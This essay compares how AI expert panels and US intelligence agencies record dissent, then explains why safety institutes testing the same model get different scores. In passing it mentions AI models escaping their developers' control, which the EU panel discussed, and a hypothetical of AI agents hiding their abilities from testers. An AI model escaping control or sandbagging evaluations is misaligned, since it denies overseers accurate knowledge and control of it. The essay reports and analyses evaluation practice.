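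Critics noticed the mismatch within days. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the panel had a mandate to document disagreement but had presented a "smoothed broad consensus" instead. They thought 40 experts from different regions and disciplines were bound to disagree, and that a scientific panel is valuable because it can show which questions are contested. The critics, who work at Umeå University in Sweden, don't oppose the panel's existence. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

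Part of their case is easy to accept. They point out that neither the report nor the documents on the panel's organisation explain how the panel settles the report's content when members disagree. They ask the panel to publish its definition of consensus, its method for handling minority positions, summaries of its meetings and records of its deliberations. Where there is no consensus, they want the panel to set out the competing scientific views and the basis for each, with standard language for how strong the evidence is. The panel could do all of this without a new mandate.

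The critics' charge that the panel smoothed over real disagreements is harder to prove. They quote the disclaimer as an admission that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members objected to something. The actual wording is only that no member is *expected* to endorse every point, which would be true even if they all did. But outsiders can't check how much the members disagreed, and that is largely what the critics are complaining about.

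Tucker and colleagues also object to the choice of subjects. They think the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms and inequalities of existing AI systems in much less depth. These priorities resemble the research agendas of some of the panel's best-known members. The critics don't question those members' integrity, but they want to know how the panel ranked its topics. A footnote would be of limited use to a member who thought that discrimination by existing systems deserved a chapter, because there would be no sentence to attach it to unless the rules also allowed dissents about what the report leaves out. Seoighe's second entry in 2024 was a dissent about an omission.

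In the panel's defence, it calls its report preliminary and plans to update it through the year, with shorter briefs on particular themes, so it has time to publish a procedure. The United Nations report also partly answers the critics' question of whether governments might filter the panel's work, as they do with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose summary for policymakers they approve line by line. According to the report's disclaimer, the panel "exercised full discretion" over what to include. If so, the members themselves are responsible for any smoothing over of disagreement.

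### The Oxford proposal for footnotes

The UN could have chosen a design with a dissent rule. While diplomats were still negotiating the panel's terms, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested separate roles for governments and experts in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, named for the AI Governance Initiative at the Oxford Martin School. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would write a yearly report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

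Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent on its own, but changing the experts' wording would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 states. The proposal compares the footnote to a treaty reservation, which lets a state join a treaty while objecting to a particular paragraph. The footnote is meant to give a government that dislikes a finding an easy way to record its objection, so that it has less reason to hold up everyone else. The researchers also doubted that a panel reporting every year on a fast-moving technology would have time to work by consensus, as the IPCC does.

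Other groups would have less say under the plan, which included two advisory councils, one for industry and one for civil society. Each council could add a footnote only if its members were unanimous. A large AI developer could therefore block a footnote that every small company on the industry council supported.

The experts would agree on the annual report by consensus, following a norm of including "all credible positions", and would have no footnotes for dissent. In most disputes this might serve readers better than a footnote, because both positions would appear in the main text with their evidence. The norm fails when the experts disagree about what counts as credible. Suppose one member believes that AI agents are already hiding their abilities from testers, and her colleagues consider this far-fetched. They could leave her view out in good conscience, and she would have no other way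 to get it into the report.

The General Assembly instead created a panel of 40 individuals, without the council of states that would have used the footnotes. It's a little odd that both the earlier proposal and the 2024 rules for the *International AI Safety Report* give the right to a footnote to governments or their nominees, and rely on the drafting process to accommodate scientists' views. Governments can withhold support from a report they dislike, which is probably why the designers considered them first.

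### The European Union's scientific panel

In the EU, a divided scientific panel can affect an AI developer. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can send the office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can do this if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and ask for measures to reduce the risk. It can also designate the model as one with systemic risk, which gives the developer additional duties.

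The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, as it announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel's powers depend on how many of them agree. The thresholds come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), and for a panel of 60 they work out as follows:

| Members in favour | What they can do | What can stop them |
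|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start preparing a qualified alert | The alert goes nowhere without a majority |
| 3 | Ask for a hearing with outside parties | The Chair may decline to pass on the request |
| 20 | Authorise a request for a company's documents | A rapporteur must make the request, and the AI Office can refuse it |
| 31 | Issue a qualified alert | The AI Office can close the alert without acting |
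| 31 | Adopt the panel's rules of procedure | The secretariat must agree |

Suppose 30 members conclude that a new model could help attackers shut down power grids, and the other 30 find the evidence too thin. The first 30 can begin drafting an alert, because members may do so at any time on their own initiative. They would not be paid for this work, since the Commission pays panel members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

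The 30 members can also ask for a hearing, which requires a request from at least three members. The Chair "may" then have the secretariat organise one, but he can refuse however many members ask. If he agrees, the secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. This is the most public step available to a minority.

Getting the company's own test results is more complicated. The 30 members pass the threshold of 20, but the request must come from a rapporteur, a member appointed to lead a particular task, who has to show that the task is impossible without the documents. If nobody has that role for the model in question, it isn't clear how the 30 could make a request. Once a request is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether it is necessary and proportionate. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.

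If the office agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task, normally two, may see them. Even if all three belong to the worried half, the other 27 members would have to vote on the alert without having read the main evidence. The sceptics among them might reasonably say that they had seen nothing to change their minds.

The 30 members who want to send the alert can't, because it takes 31 votes. The regulation requires a majority of all members, not of votes cast, so a member who is ill or undecided has the same effect as one who votes no. A "silence procedure", in which members who don't object by a deadline count as agreeing, would reverse this, and the panel's rules of procedure are supposed to cover it. After a failed vote, the regulation doesn't oblige anyone to record the count, keep the draft, or disclose that half the panel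 was alarmed. The public probably wouldn't find out, though the AI Office probably would, since it runs the secretariat together with the Commission's research centre.

The regulation does not forbid the worried members from speaking out as individuals, but they must not reveal confidential information and could lose their seats if they did. They could tell a newspaper that they feared for the power grid, but not describe the company documents that had frightened them.

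If one sceptic changes sides, the alert passes by 31 to 29. It must contain the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, but the regulation gives the 29 no right to attach their own reasons. Unless the panel chooses to include the vote count, the alert would look the same as one with unanimous support. The office again has two weeks to act or close the file, but this time the regulation doesn't require it to explain a decision to close.

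The regulation's preamble cites the possible consequences for the company to justify the majority rule, which is a fair reason to set a high bar for sending an alert. But the preamble doesn't explain why the office shouldn't receive the minority's reasons, which would help the office judge how much weight the alert deserves.

A simple count also treats all 60 members as equally informed about every subject, which was always unlikely. According to Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, EU governments had to approve the regulation and used that power to obtain national quotas. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country could supply someone ready for the work. Even with 60 excellent members, a panel that covers both cyberattacks and fundamental rights will have only a few specialists in each. If eight members understood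 biological weapons and all eight were alarmed by a model, they would need to persuade 23 others to reach a majority. A record showing that the eight specialists voted one way and most of the generalists the other would be more useful to the AI Office than the total.

The panel could fix much of this itself. The regulation has no provision on minority opinions, but it doesn't rule them out, and it lets the panel add more specific procedures for alerts to its own rules. For instance, the panel could require every alert to include the vote and a page from the losing side, or it could send the AI Office any draft with at least 20 supporters. There is a precedent in EU food safety law, which already has a rule for diverging scientific opinions.

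It is hard to establish whether the panel has done anything of the kind. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the rules of procedure on a Commission website. The panel's page, the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, was last updated on 5 November 2026 and has the list of members, their declarations of interest and their signed confidentiality and commitment forms, but no rules of procedure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a separate body for companies and civil society groups, adopted its rules on 16 November.

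The panel adopts its rules by a majority of its members, but only "on a proposal by and in agreement with the Secretariat". The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, is half of the secretariat, so it has a say over whether a minority can add anything to those alerts. It might welcome the additional information, or it might prefer not to have a file showing that 30 experts wanted action on a model that it left alone.

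### Working without formal votes

The qualified alert has become less central than the Commission once expected. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor general-purpose models for a year, until its full powers began in August 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months. The AI Office no longer needs an alert to question a company. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

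So far the panel seems to have exerted its influence less formally. It held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which AI models had escaped their developers' control. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every containment breach, any effects on the EU, and any later changes to their safety practices. The Commission's account doesn't mention a qualified alert.

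This is probably quicker than finding a rapporteur and 20 supporters, and the questions were good, but it leaves less of a record. If the AI Office turns down a formal request, it must give the panel its reasons and report the decision to the AI Board, which represents the member states. If a member suggests a question informally and the office drops it, the regulation doesn't require the office to do either. At the November meeting, the office invited members to propose topics for the panel's future work, again "for discussion with the AI Office". If a topic is dropped in that discussion, the member may have little evidence of having proposed it.

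### Overlapping membership

The panels share a number of people, so an expert who loses an argument on one panel may face some of the same people on another. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and is one of the EU's 60 experts. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. On the EU panel, Maksym Andriushchenko, Fredrik Heintz and Charlotte Stix also worked on that report, and at least six more members reviewed it informally, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

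Some overlap between the panels is unavoidable, because few people know the subject well and governments all want the same ones. But a minister who finds the three panels in agreement shouldn't count them as three separate confirmations. The same few people may have drafted or reviewed the shared conclusion each time, and they may have overruled the same colleague's objection more than once.

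## How do intelligence agencies print dissent inside a joint assessment?

US law requires a National Intelligence Estimate to include the views of agencies that disagree with it. An estimate is the agencies' most formal joint judgement on a question, such as whether a foreign government is building a nuclear weapon. By contrast, if the EU's scientific panel voted 31 to 29 to send an alert, the 29 would have no right to attach their reasons. The American requirement is the clearest working case of inclusion by default, and agencies have followed it long enough to show where it fails.

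### The law and Directive 203

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts, produces the estimates. Federal law (50 U.S.C. § 3027) requires it to include "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community". These elements are whole agencies, such as the CIA, and the intelligence branches of departments such as State and Energy.

The section lists no grounds for the Council to leave a view out. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* quotes looser wording, under which the Council includes alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate". That would let the Council decide whether to include an agency's dissent. The phrase isn't in the current Code, whose text Congress enacted in 2004.

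But only agencies have this right, so an analyst who disagrees with her own agency can't use it. The law doesn't specify where a dissent should go, or whether it needs a name and reasons. The duty covers estimates but not the Council's other joint assessments, which the same section also defines. The Director of National Intelligence can also replace Council members at will, including any who insist on printing an unwelcome view.

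*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the director's office (ODNI) known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, applies to all the agencies' analysis and not just to estimates. Under its wording, which is weaker than the statute's, analysts "should" fully consider significant differences between agencies and bring them to the attention of "customers", meaning the officials who read the analysis.

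The directive also gives the agencies a common scale for how likely something is:

| Term | Permitted synonym | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

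Confidence levels are not assigned percentages. They can depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the subject. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, an analyst should write that an attack is likely, then say in a new sentence that she has low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one informant.

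With these terms, two agencies can show fairly precisely how they disagree. If one calls an attack likely and the other calls it unlikely, their estimates differ by 10 to 60 percentage points. If both call it likely but only one has high confidence, they probably disagree about the sources.

ODNI has an ombuds, an official who hears complaints in confidence from analysts who think someone has distorted a judgement for political reasons. Analysts at other agencies normally have to try their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds can arbitrate, make recommendations and start an inquiry, but the directive doesn't give the ombuds the power to print an analyst's dissent.

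### From draft to footnote

According to the Congressional Research Service, an estimate begins with terms of reference, which set out the main questions and who will draft the answers. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then review it together, which can take a long time. Finally, the heads of the relevant agencies and the Director of National Intelligence consider it.

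Suppose the draft calls it likely that a certain country will test a missile within a year, but the Navy's intelligence office thinks this unlikely. If the Navy's representative persuades the others at the coordination meeting, they change the sentence. If not, the Navy can record its dissent, which the agencies call "taking a footnote" even when the dissent appears in the main text or in a box. The estimate would keep "likely" as the judgement of most agencies and give the Navy's view beside it.

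Without a footnote, the drafters might have settled on "may test a missile", wording that every agency could accept but that was too vague to be useful. The footnote rule also helps the majority, which can state its view plainly without having to persuade the Navy. But the head of Navy intelligence can still drop the objection at the final stage, even if the Navy's analysts disagree.

### Iraq's weapons, 2002

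In September 2002, as the Bush administration made the case for war, senators on the intelligence committee asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks and finished at the start of October, days before Congress voted to authorise the use of force.

Most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a bomb within the decade. Much of the argument was about high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies, including the CIA, thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at great speed.

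The Energy Department runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories and employs centrifuge specialists, who considered the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges and probably meant for something else. The department still agreed with the majority, on other evidence, that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) also disputed the conclusion. It believed Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. But it did not find a compelling case that he had a comprehensive programme, and it refused to predict when a programme it couldn't see would succeed. INR accepted the Energy Department's technical view of the tubes and thought they were most likely meant for artillery rockets. It cited the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis tested the tubes, and how little they did to hide the purchases.

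A senator who read only the summary of the classified estimate, the "Key Judgments", would have seen both dissents and the names of the agencies behind them. The summary's first paragraph referred readers to INR's view, which appeared in full at the end of the summary. The Energy Department's view of the tubes appeared in brackets after the majority's.

INR also considered reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this objection appeared in a box about the aluminium tubes, some 60 pages from the passage on uranium. The president later included the uranium claim in his State of the Union address, and the White House had to withdraw it.

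In early October the CIA released an unclassified paper for the public that drew on the same work. It said that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" thought they were for conventional weapons, but it didn't say that the doubters included the department with the centrifuge specialists. It also left out INR's broader dissent and one from the Air Force, which flies drones and did not accept that Iraq was building them mainly to spread chemical and biological agents. The paper omitted many phrases such as "we judge", so some opinions looked like facts.

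The Senate intelligence committee's inquiry, published in July 2004, found that most of the estimate's major judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence, including that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The evidence on the tubes pointed to conventional rockets. The committee also criticised the public paper for dropping caveats and the names of dissenting agencies, noting that those agencies were widely regarded as the leading experts on the points they disputed. American inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion found no revived nuclear programme.

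Dissenting agencies can also be wrong, so decision-makers should not always believe them. INR did not dissent from the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the Energy Department wrongly thought that the nuclear programme had restarted. Under a dissent rule, agencies can print only the disagreements they actually have, so readers of the estimate got no warning where the agencies all relied on the same bad sources or shared the same assumption.

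The estimate also used confidence levels poorly. The agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, but the estimate used confidence language without explaining it, according to a National Intelligence University research paper. Readers could see that most agencies were surer than INR, but would have struggled to tell whether those agencies had better evidence. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the estimate, Congress required reviews of whether intelligence analysis properly expresses uncertainty. The first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007.

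### The origin of COVID-19

In the Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, which President Biden requested in 2021, the agencies agreed that the virus was not a biological weapon. They also agreed that people could plausibly have caught it either from an animal or through a laboratory accident. They disagreed about which was more likely:

| Origin | August 2021 | June 2023 | January 2025 |
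|---|---|---|---|
| Natural exposure to an animal | Four unnamed agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | Four unnamed agencies and the Council, confidence not given | Four unnamed agencies and the Council, confidence unclear |
| Laboratory or research accident | One unnamed agency, moderate confidence | Energy Department and FBI, confidence not given | CIA and Energy Department, low confidence; FBI, moderate confidence |
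| Undecided | Three unnamed agencies | CIA and one unnamed agency | Unclear |

The 2021 assessment set out the cases for a natural origin and a laboratory accident in separate sections of its main text, rather than presenting one as the majority view and the other in a footnote. Analysts who favoured a natural origin pointed out that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals, and that far more farmers, hunters and traders than laboratory workers handle animals in China. Analysts who favoured a laboratory accident pointed to risky research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, weak safety precautions there, and the first recorded clusters, which were all in Wuhan. The assessment also described evidence that could settle the question, such as proof that a laboratory in Wuhan had held the virus before the outbreak.

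The short public version also includes the disagreement. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* is only about a page and a half long, but it gives the number of agencies on each side, their confidence levels and a line or two on their reasons. So a summary can include a dissent without becoming much longer.

Neither version named the agencies, so readers could count them but couldn't tell which employed people who knew about viruses. The four agencies and the Council on one side had low confidence, while the single agency on the other had moderate confidence, so the split was less decisive than the count made it look. The agencies also broke their own rule against combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence: "Most agencies also assess with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered."

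ODNI (2023), a report that Congress had demanded, named three of the agencies but omitted every confidence level, as ProPublica pointed out. According to press reports, the Energy Department had moved from undecided to favoring a laboratory origin with low confidence, while the FBI favored it with moderate confidence. The two agencies had reached the same conclusion "for different reasons", which the report did not give. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if, for example, the Energy Department's reasons were technical and the FBI's came from an informant than if each agency thought the other's evidence was worthless.

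A minister would learn more from both documents than from either alone, but neither names the four agencies. An official told ProPublica that the agencies accepted the same facts but drew different conclusions. The assessments attribute most of the disagreement to how agencies weighed secret reporting against scientific publications, as well as the gaps in both. More detail on that weighing would have been more useful than the number of agencies holding each view.

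In January 2025, the CIA moved slightly from its undecided position on the origin of COVID-19. It assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, but still considered both plausible, according to a statement quoted by CBS News. News reports at the time said the shift was not based on new intelligence, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

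The National Intelligence Council recorded the change in a memo dated 17 January 2025. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, sued for the memo and obtained a heavily redacted copy in June 2026. In a covering letter, ODNI (2026) listed seven other agencies and departments, including the CIA, the FBI and the Energy Department, that had withheld parts of the released documents. Some relied on an exemption for privileged communications within and between agencies, which could cover much of the argument between agencies.

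A second release in November 2026 uncovered the redacted sentence "CIA has low confidence in this judgment," according to Hart's *The Lab-Leak Memos*. This newsletter article strongly favours the laboratory explanation but quotes the memo at length. The CIA had announced the same confidence level 22 months earlier, so it's hard to see what the redaction protected. The memo followed Directive 203 and stated the confidence level in a separate sentence, which made it clearer for officials but also easier for a censor to remove while leaving the conclusion in place.

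Hart also quotes a footnote in the memo explaining that new wording about "research-related incidents" does not reflect a change in the FBI's assessment. Two other agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but their names are still secret. Readers also can't tell which judgements were affected or whether the agencies became more or less confident in them.

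That memo contains the latest count ODNI has released. In ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (June 2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, endorsed the laboratory explanation and accused career officials of helping to manipulate the assessments. A CIA officer made related allegations in testimony that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published. Gabbard's announcement gives no new position or confidence level for any agency, so it is a director's view and shouldn't replace the positions of the four agencies and the Council in a tally.

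Some disagreement never reached the tally. In 2020, scientists at a medical intelligence centre inside the Defense Intelligence Agency judged it plausible that an engineered virus had escaped from the Wuhan institute. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* notes that the public summary of 2021 didn't mention their analysis. The omission doesn't by itself prove suppression, since the summary didn't cite any individual analysis. But the scientists worked for one part of the agency, and the tally recorded only the agency's position.

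Recording the split also did little to resolve it. According to Hart, the Council wrote "No specific action planned" beside the first two gaps in an October 2023 memo on gaps in the evidence. By January 2025, the agencies planned a new panel of outside experts to study the question independently. U.S. Right to Know found no indication in the memo of who would serve on the panel or whether anyone had set it up.

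### Could AI agencies use the same system?

The aluminium tubes are the closest precedent for a dispute about an AI model. Engineers had to judge whether a technology could do a dangerous job, and the best specialists were not in the agency that led the argument. The CIA's public paper stated that all the experts agreed the tubes "could" be used in centrifuges. This was a much weaker claim than saying Iraq meant to use them that way, but a hurried reader could easily miss the difference. Similarly, two AI agencies could agree that a model can write attack code but disagree about whether criminals could do much with it.

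Intelligence agencies have a coordinating body to help with such disputes, which AI safety agencies may lack. The National Intelligence Council "plays a central role in coordinating intelligence products", according to ODNI's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024*, and the law makes it central to the government's analysis. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the defence act creates a similar body for AI with a duty to collect dissents from the agencies that test models. Handling disputes is harder across borders, because the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office don't answer to the same government.

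The Council could write an estimate on AI. But section 3027 protects only the views of intelligence agencies, and CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department, isn't one. If the NSA thought a model could break into power stations and CAISI's tests suggested otherwise, the NSA would have a right to have its view included in the estimate, but CAISI would have no such right. The Council could consult CAISI and report its results, but it wouldn't have to.

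A shared vocabulary would be easier to arrange, though the agencies couldn't just copy the table in Directive 203. AI testers often report what share of attempts succeed. If a model completes an attack in 30% of attempts, an official using the intelligence scale might call a real attack "unlikely". Yet an attacker who can try a hundred times may be almost certain to get in. The agencies would have to define the event they are judging, such as a small criminal group using the model to shut down a hospital within a year, and then apply the scale to it.

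AI agencies would also have to agree on what makes confidence high or low. An intelligence analyst may have low confidence because an informant is unreliable, while an AI tester may have low confidence because she had only two days with the model. More testing time might raise the tester's confidence but not the analyst's. Readers couldn't tell the reason from the label "low confidence" alone, so the agencies would need to print it beside the label.

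No published intelligence assessment of AI risk appears to contain a dissent. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, ODNI's annual threat assessment of March 2026 covered AI prominently and described China as "the most capable competitor in this field". The passages quoted there give one view and don't attribute it to particular agencies. Agencies may disagree about AI in classified assessments, but the public would see the dissent only if officials declassified it along with the finding.

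## Why can two safety agencies test the same AI system and disagree?

A test score depends on the AI system, the software that testers put around the model, the time and money they spend on testing, and their rules for counting a success. If two agencies make different choices about any of these, they can get different results without either making a mistake. Even if they make the same choices, their results can differ by chance. Agencies with identical results can still disagree about whether the system is dangerous.

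### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on the same public sets of questions. They wanted to see how well their methods matched, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government testing bodies.

The model scored 89.9% on primary-school maths problems when Singapore's institute tested it, 94.8% when the UK's did and 96.4% when the US institute did. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples. When the institutes compared their code and logs, they found two causes. Their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on how long the model's reasoning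 could be. A model that runs out of space before it writes its answer gets no marks, even if its reasoning is correct. After the teams fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the same model scored 82.7 out of 100 when the US institute tested it, 77.5 when Singapore's did and 73.3 when the UK's did. This time the gap came from differences in prompting rather than a bug. The US team had spent longer refining its prompts and had given the model detailed instructions, while the other two had given it basic ones. Testers call this work elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do.

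The British score is probably a better guide to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a skilled user could get. An agency looking for dangerous abilities usually needs the skilled-user score, because a low score on a low-effort test could mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The institutes found that reporting a range of scores across several levels of effort was more informative than choosing one.

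These disputes were easy to settle because the model was open to everyone, the staff met weekly and no decision depended on the results. It's harder to compare results when agencies test an unreleased model. The American and British institutes both tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, but they ran "separate but complementary tests" and published only the American results on biology, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Readers therefore can't tell whether the two institutes would have agreed on biology.

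### Versions, safeguards and harnesses

Agencies may think they are testing the same model when they aren't. Developers update their models, and hosting companies may run a compressed copy that behaves slightly differently. In their 2024 exercise, the institutes listed the version, the compression and the hardware among the small differences that can change a score.

Safeguards can make a larger difference. When the non-profit METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it both the final model and a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked some of the usual restrictions. Suppose one agency tests only the public version of a model, which refuses to write attack code, while another tests a version that doesn't refuse. The first reports that the model won't help attackers, and the second reports that it can. Both are right, but the first result applies to ordinary users today, while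 the second is about what could happen if someone stole the model or got around its safeguards.

A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. Both were for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

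With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had built to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The difference is similar to working on a puzzle over several days with only notes, rather than with both notes and memory.

The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results separate the two effects:

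| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made a difference of at least 35 points at every level of effort. An agency using the Standard harness would conclude that more thinking helps Astra enormously (apart from the odd result at "none"), while one using the Provider Adapter would conclude that it hardly matters.

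ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its own developer's features. An agency that wants to know what people could do with Astra should care more about the Provider Adapter score, since anyone with access to those features can use them. An agency that had ignored OpenAI's setup would have badly underestimated the model. It might reasonably be wary of a setup that the developer prefers, because OpenAI benefits from higher scores and had complained about low ones before, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself.

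Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, overlooking that the 7.8% came from a different harness, the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

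### Budgets, tools and broken tests

The setup doesn't always matter this much. In its third joint exercise, the international network later tested several settings one at a time. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which focused on agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The UK's institute led the part on hacking and ran tests with the EU AI Office and Australia's institute, using two openly available models labelled E and F in the report.

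The models had to find hidden strings of text in deliberately vulnerable computer systems, a common exercise for security professionals. Forty hard tasks came from a benchmark called Cybench, and 79 easier ones came from another called Intercode. The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads and writes). Then they varied the token limit, the prompts, the tools and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

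Most of these changes had little effect. Model E had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes because the model was mostly repeating itself without making progress. Taking away one of the agent's tools reduced its success only slightly, because it usually found another way to run the same commands. It used far more tokens, though, so a missing tool might reduce success more if an agency also set a low token limit.

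Higher temperatures hurt one of the two models. The main text says it was Model E, while the list of key findings at the end says it was Model F. The charts and statistical analysis support the main text, so an official who read only the key findings would be misinformed about which model was affected.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the baseline prompt, Model E succeeded in about 67% of attempts on Intercode and 10% on Cybench. Both benchmarks are well known, so it would not have been unusual for one agency to use only Intercode and another only Cybench. They could then have reached opposite conclusions about the same model's "hacking ability".

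Some of the tests were also broken. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent couldn't download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A better model might have got around these faults, but they may have made both models look weaker than they were.

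Because the institutes shared their benchmarks, the same fault could have led them all to a score that was too low. Agreement between two agencies is weaker evidence if they used the same test, just as agreement between intelligence agencies about Iraq was weaker evidence because they relied on the same sources.

These results come from two fairly weak models and small changes to the setup, so agencies shouldn't conclude that token limits and tools never matter. Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could hide the abilities of a more capable model. They recommend trying different settings on a few tasks before each full test.

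### Who decides what counts as a success?

On a maths problem, the grader only needs to know the right answer. But many safety tests require someone to decide whether a response was harmful, and graders often disagree.

The network's second joint exercise tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model graded the responses first and people then checked them. The AI and human graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. They disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one test, a user asked whether a lock of a named person's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained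 what the test would need. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human grader thought it would help the user go ahead.

In the third exercise, Singapore's institute led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. People and AI graders disagreed more often than before, on 15% to 41% of tasks depending on the language and the grader. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For example, some agents started a malicious task and then paused to ask the user a question. People marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI graders marked it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished.

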